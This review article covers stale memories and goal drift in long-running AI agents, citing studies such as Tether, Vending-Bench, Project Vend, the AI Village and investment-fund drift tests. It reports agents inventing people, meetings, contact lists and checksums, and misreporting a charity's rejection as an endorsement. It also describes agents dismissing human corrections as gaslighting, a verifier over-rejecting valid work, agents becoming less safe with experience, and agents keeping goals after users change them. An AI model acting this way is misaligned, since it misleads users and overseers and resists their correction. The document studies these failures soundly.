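*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from saved conclusions that remain after the facts behind them are corrected. A simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and saved the yes/no conclusions it drew from them. The software corrected each wrong fact twenty steps after it arrived. On 462 later questions, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time when an outdated conclusion stayed in its prompt and 99.6% of the time when the researchers removed it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave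 99.1%, so the extra text didn't cause the drop.

The harm was greater in a test where answering a question required looking up a chain of facts. In 38 cases, a later update made a stored intermediate answer wrong. Keeping that answer lowered one model's accuracy from 92.1% to 55.3% and another's from 97.4% to 76.3%.

The computer scientist Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each conclusion a separate reasoning program reaches. In the shop, the conclusion "no order this week" would have two reasons, the count of 41 and the sales rate. If the owner withdraws the count, the system withdraws the conclusion and anything that rests on it. A conclusion stays if it has another complete set of reasons, such as an instruction from the owner not to order.

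Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each conclusion with every set of assumptions that would support it. The program can then switch between assumptions, for example from the scanner's count to the supplier's, without working everything out again.

Despite the name, these systems only keep conclusions consistent with their premises. They can't check whether a premise is true, so somebody still has to discover that the count was wrong.

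### Recording what a conclusion depends on

Doyle's system received its reasons from a program that stated them explicitly, but a language model has to extract them from conversations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, 2026) built a system called Tether to do this and tested it on agents that release software, research data or manufactured parts.

In one test, the agent checks a software library, the model it uses, and the digital key used to sign that model. All three pass, and the agent saves the results. Twenty-two conversations later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. Six conversations after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent searches its memory for the library and finds only the old pass, which was correct when the agent saved it. The user didn't mention the library when reporting that the key had been revoked,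 so the two entries don't contradict each other.

When Tether saves a result, it also saves the exact versions of everything the result depends on. Before the agent reads a result, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the result as unsettled rather than false, because a failed premise removes the reason for a conclusion without proving the opposite. The agent then has to check the result again.

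The table covers objects that no longer passed because something they depended on had failed. The last column gives the average number of checks across all objects.

| What the agent did | Failing objects it published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| Checked everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Used ordinary notes | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Discarded all old results after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Used Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

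Giving the agent more to read was much less effective. When the agent with ordinary notes and the model that wrote those notes could both see the entire store, the agent still published 25% of these failing objects. It had the evidence but often failed to connect the key with the library.

Tether works only if it captures the dependencies. In the main test, users stated them in the same message that asked for the check. When users stated them in an earlier conversation, the agent published 9.4% of the failing objects, and when they stated them in a later one, 22.1%. Missing links caused nearly all of these errors. The agent published 40 of 81 failing objects when a link was missing, but one of 370 when the chain was complete. When a weaker model kept the record in the main test, the agent published 30% of the failing objects. Wang and colleagues recommend checking everything if links may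 be missing and a single bad publication would be unacceptable.

### Which conclusions need repair

Many conclusions still hold after a fact behind them is corrected. Suppose the agent orders more boxes whenever there are fewer than 20 or a strike is about to delay deliveries, and both seem to be true. If the owner then finds 41 boxes on the shelf, the strike is still reason enough to order. In Chae and colleagues' main experiment, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards.

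Chae and colleagues call a set of reasons a certificate if it is enough to settle a conclusion. In the example, the strike and the low count are each a certificate. They prove that an agent needs to record only one certificate for each conclusion, provided that it reasons correctly and rebuilds the affected conclusions in order, from all their inputs. After every correction, the stored conclusions will then agree with the facts in the record, including any that are still wrong.

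They also had a language model list only the entries that supported each conclusion. For the longest chains of reasoning, the lists covered about half of the real dependencies, but following them still found at least 95% of the outdated conclusions. Following random lists of the same length found about two thirds. Following lists of only the inputs that could have changed the conclusion by themselves found about 84%. In the example, such a list would be empty, because either reason was enough on its own.

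With selective lists, the assistant rebuilt only about half as many conclusions. But writing the lists took about 100,000 tokens per run with one model and 12,500 with a cheaper one, while the repairs they avoided would have taken only about 2,500. For short yes/no questions, rebuilding everything would have used fewer tokens. Lists are more useful when rechecking each conclusion takes more resources, such as a laboratory test.

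The order of repair also matters. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every affected entry before rebuilding any, so that the agent can't act on an old conclusion in the meantime. A rebuilt entry returns only after it passes validation and everything it depends on has returned. In systems without this kind of repair, 69.8% to 94.3% of the invalid memories remained exposed to the agent. *MEMOREPAIR* reduced this to zero, but the experiment gave it a complete record of what had influenced what.

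Repairing the record doesn't undo what the agent has done. If the agent ordered twenty boxes because of an error, the order stays with the supplier until somebody cancels it. The agent may also read the log of that order and reach the same wrong conclusion again, even though the owner removed it from the record.

### Do source marks help?

If a record shows where each entry came from, an agent could use that to decide which entries to trust. Chen and colleagues found that marking each entry's origin reduced the number of stores that ended mostly false in only two of five models, although they had expected it to help. One model's probability of copying a false claim fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%.

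The researchers then tried accurate, misleading and randomly ordered marks. All five models did best with accurate marks and worst with misleading ones. Random marks also did harm, with results closer to those for misleading marks than for accurate ones. These tests used only three companies, and the pattern didn't hold when the researchers added partly accurate marks. But the main result makes sense. Knowing which records are scans and which are agent-written notes helps the agent choose between them if scans are right 95% of the time and notes 70%, but not if both are right 80% of the time.

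Knowing where an entry came from helps with repair even when it doesn't predict whether the entry is accurate. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that influenced it, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. An agent needs a record of both so that it can trace what a false entry may have affected, then check whether each affected conclusion is still supported. None of the benchmarks the survey lists tests the whole chain from source to action.

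An agent can also lose track of an entry's origin when it combines sources. If it merges a scan and a supplier's message into one summary, the supplier's claim may look as reliable as the scan. The memory library in *Ground Truth First* (2026) prevents this by giving mixed content no more trust than its least trusted source. It presents a fact as unverified if only a third party supports it, and it keeps old values after new ones replace them.

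Links to sources also let an agent reserve resource-intensive checks for doubtful cases. TierMem, the system by Zhu and colleagues, is instructed to answer from summaries only if they state the answer explicitly, and otherwise goes back to the raw log. But a summary that gives the miscopied count of 41 boxes states an answer explicitly, so the system would probably use it without looking at the scan.

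## False notes and drifting goals in long-running agents

Most of the experiments on stored errors used invented companies, puzzles or simulated households, and the researchers often planted the errors themselves. Operators who have run agents for weeks or months on open-ended work describe false notes that nobody planted.

In 2025, the developer Joel Zhang had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent summarised its recent history every 100 turns and summarised those summaries every 1,000 turns. It also kept a list of goals. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which the original game doesn't contain. The agent spent many hours looking for TEA.

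Google calls the worst form of this problem "context poisoning". False information about the game gets into both the goals and the summaries, and the agent then pursues something impossible, sometimes for a very long time. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the same context and tried to point out hallucinations. But Google names this reviewer as one cause of the fixations, which isn't surprising, because it had the same weights and the same false notes as the player.

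Someone outside the run fixed part of the problem by changing the prompt for the second run, telling the model to play as a complete newcomer and ignore its prior knowledge of the game. The agent then avoided several of its earlier mistakes, though it may also have lost some useful knowledge.

### Agents that run shops

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. Agents often read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. When they then couldn't restock the machine, they looked for a dramatic explanation instead of checking the inventory again later.

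In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misremembered a rule. The business would fail after ten days of unpaid fees, but the agent thought it would fail after ten days without sales, and declared it closed. The fee was still charged every day, which was evidence that the business was open. The agent kept its false belief by concluding that somebody was stealing from a closed account, and it wrote a report to the FBI.

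Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar mistake without help. It had given up, but hundreds of messages later it reread an old email and noticed that the supplier had sent it after the failed attempt to restock. It then restocked the machine and made some sales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited less from its records because it never read back the long summaries it wrote every day.

Filling the context window doesn't explain these failures. Across nine models, the day the window filled had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day sales stopped. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and the test has since become harder. *AutoVend* (2026) mentions a second version that lasts a simulated year.

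Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's office under the name Claudius. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

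After employees objected, Claudius made a note of a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the note, Claudius had learned there that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to normal work. The invented meeting made its record consistent again and even improved its behaviour, but didn't make the record more accurate. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered.

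Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, in which newer models ran the shop and did much better. One of the most useful changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Claudius could also always see what it had paid for each item. An AI manager called Seymour Cash was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic points out that the manager and Claudius were the same model and shared many blind spots. When Claudius mistook a vote on the manager's name for an election and announced that an employee had become chief executive, humans had to reverse the decision.

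### A contact list that never existed

In the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, models from several companies each have a computer and a lasting memory, and share a group chat. While the agents were planning a public event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents accepted it, and they all lost more than eight hours to it. According to a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the agents spent hours searching their shared drive for the list, and o3 reported checksums, which are computed from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. The summary may contain mistakes of its own.

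The agents also remembered sign-up responses that had supposedly gone missing. An organiser told them that one of them had probably made this up and that "you all recorded it to your memory". The agents couldn't settle the question from their memories, but three days later Claude Opus 4 settled it by opening the sign-up form, where it found eight real responses.

Corrections from humans don't always work. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents in the Village spent a day searching for a document they had imagined. When humans told them that it didn't exist, the agents took this for gaslighting, because their logs all agreed. But the logs proved only that the agents had searched. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that presented the incident as agents choosing to trust their shared experience over the people in charge.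 Any agent that reads this history has a reason to reject later corrections.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

The Village agents also built a tool that checks who is eligible for benefits, and emailed charities about it. The only replies were two rejections from Heifer International, and Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces how the agents came to misreport them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined, but also that it had reviewed the tool and that the review counted as "social proof". Claude Opus 4.1 had received the other rejection and understood it correctly, but its memory then contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim. Over dozens of emails, Opus first mixed the two together and eventually wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

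This should have been an easy case for self-checking, because the evidence against the claim was in the same memory file, and every prompt included the whole file. The agent never compared the two entries. Humans discovered the problem by reading the emails, and the operators told the agents to stop sending unsolicited ones.

Tekofsky also found that o3 often invented placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, and later forgot that the placeholders were fake, probably when it condensed its memory.

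### Lessons that agents save and don't follow

A correct note can also have no effect. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a coding agent based on Claude that saves a lesson after each failure and reads its lessons at the start of every conversation. The same bug still happened five times.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar problem in the Village in May 2026. It sent duplicate feedback to other agents although its memory contained a rule to check for its own earlier messages first. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* quotes its conclusion from the chat that "rules in memory don't run themselves". Opus put seven short rules in a file to read every session and moved the stories behind them to another file. To catch duplicates, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocks a message until the agent has filled in a short form. These measures seem sensible, and a similar procedure helped Claudius,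 but the agents built them on a day when they had no other work, so nobody could see whether they helped.

### What single cases can't show

These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Operators tend to write about striking episodes, and Anthropic's employees were trying to trick the shop. The accounts also leave out every false note that nobody noticed. So errors that an outsider could easily expose are probably overrepresented, and a false note that fits everything else in the record may never appear in a report.

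The cause of a failure is also hard to identify. The Village runs one instance of each model, with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly misclicked, recorded the results as software bugs, and came to expect more bugs. The operators ask whether a fresh instance would have developed the same habit. They can't tell from a single history, but they could find out by running several copies with and without those notes. A longer history doesn't remove this problem. Takase's *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) draws on about 4,000 recorded conversations from five months of work with agents, but warns that its counts describe one team at one small business.

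Newer models also do better. o3 had invented resources and abandoned its goals, but by the end of 2025 the Village's operators had not seen GPT-5.2 do either.

### When the record is the standard

Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages a shop in San Francisco set up by Andon Labs. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged training but took no further action. Andon Labs finally asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision.

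Luna's mistake differs from a wrong stock count. An attendance policy exists only because somebody adopted it, so the agent has to read the policy to find out what it requires. Likewise, an agent's record of its own commitments partly determines what it should do later. Claudius had the same problem when it announced a plan to end discount codes and then offered them again within days. It may not have believed anything false about discounts, but it didn't do what it had told its customers it would do.

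A consistently applied policy can still be unfair or illegal, and an agent with good reasons can change a plan, as long as it tells the people who rely on it. If the agent's private note differs from what it promised, the promise takes precedence. For example, if it told the staff that five late arrivals lead to a warning and then wrote down three, the staff are entitled to the rule they were told.

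The user decides whether a note about their wishes is true. If the stock agent's notes include "the owner prefers morning deliveries", the owner's original message is better evidence than a paraphrase, but it shows only what the owner asked for that day. The owner may have misspoken or since changed their mind, and the agent can often find out by asking.

### Consistent with the last note, far from the first instruction

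An agent that rewrites its instructions can drift far from the original ones while staying consistent at every step. Suppose the shop uses three boxes a day, so a month's supply is 90, and there are 60 on the shelf.

| Version | Text | What the agent does with 60 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's instruction | Don't let the shelf run empty, but never hold more than a month's supply | Nothing |
| First note | Keep the shelf stocked, up to a month's supply | Nothing |
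| Second note | Keep about a month's supply on the shelf | Orders about 30 |
| Third note | Never let stock fall below a month's supply | Orders at least 30, and more before any are used |

Each note is close to the one before it, so an agent that compares only neighbouring versions might approve them all. But by the third note, the owner's upper limit has become a lower limit, and an agent that follows that note exactly will almost always break the owner's rule. The agent would see the mistake immediately if it compared the third note with the original instruction.

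Goals can also drift without any rewriting. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal. In the Village, agents brainstorming how to use a tool for calling humans settled on a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a plan covering 24 time zones, and the project collapsed. Agents that check other agents' work can drift too. A verifier that aims only to keep out anything doubtful may reject results that already do what the user wanted.

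### Measuring goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal, though never a direct order to switch. Their main score is

$$GD=\phi_b-\phi_e$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal, and $\phi_b$ is the share in a comparison run without pressure. (They count negative scores as zero.) If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

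With a short statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. The models failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought new ones that didn't fit the goal.

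An agent that has drifted from its goal wouldn't necessarily notice the problem if asked what its goal was. At the end of the test that combined a switch with pressure, GPT-4o mini named a goal other than its assigned one in a large majority of runs. Its answers were consistent with its behaviour, which was also wrong.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message of repeated text. Most models then drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction isn't the main problem. They suspect that models imitate the pattern of their own earlier actions. To test this, they replaced those actions with random text, and drift rose with the number of random examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that copies random text can't use its trading tools and automatically gets the worst score. Most of the correlations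 also weren't statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They scored the agent's current holdings at each step:

$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in those that don't. An agent with 70% in the first group and 30% in the second scores 0.3 and can return to zero by correcting its portfolio.

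Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps, but several had trouble recovering when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer history with a change of goal.

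This matters to anyone who upgrades an agent's model and keeps its record, because the new model may repeat the old one's behavior. But the evidence is preliminary. The models were given a complete transcript rather than notes, and in the first of these tests they were all given the same one. In a second setting, a simulated emergency room, the history had quite a different effect.

### Safety behaviour as memory grows

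*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested whether an agent's experience can make it less safe. One experiment measured how often a coding agent refused harmful requests, first without memory and then with strategies it had drawn from earlier tasks. Other tests gave agents records of past successes and failures, and a model and a human judged their responses. Agents became less safe as they accumulated experience, and some began to exploit simple rules of thumb that had correlated with past success. In one experiment, safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a check after 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong.

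An agent's goals can drift even if every entry in its record is true. Suppose a shop's agent records that customers who got a refund gave it five stars. If it then offers refunds to people who didn't ask for them, it is using an accurate record to pursue a goal the owner never set. Checking the notes against the ratings would only confirm that the notes are accurate. To detect the drift, the agent would have to check its conduct against the owner's instructions, which its record of successes may not include.

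### Fixed instructions, read again

A clear instruction that the agent can't rewrite reduces drift. Arike and colleagues added a few sentences to the fixed instructions at the start of the context, telling the agent to treat one goal as its only goal, spend its whole budget on it, and completely ignore the other. The model processes these instructions again at every step. Drift fell significantly for every model and both goals, and it almost disappeared in tests that only put the agent under pressure. It persisted in tests that required the agent to switch goals, even with the stronger wording.

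The added sentences also made the instruction more precise, so some of the earlier "drift" may have been a reasonable reading of a vague request. Menon and colleagues found evidence for this. When they stated that the budget included stocks the agent already held, GPT-5-mini's adherence went from imperfect to consistent, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. Neither study varied how often the agent read its instructions, so the benefit of frequent rereading is plausible but unmeasured. Meiklejohn's agent repeated its mistakes even though it reread its lessons in every conversation.

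An agent can also err by keeping a goal after the user has changed it. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original instruction to ask for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. Their new trades were consistent with their earlier ones but not with the edited instruction at the top of the context.
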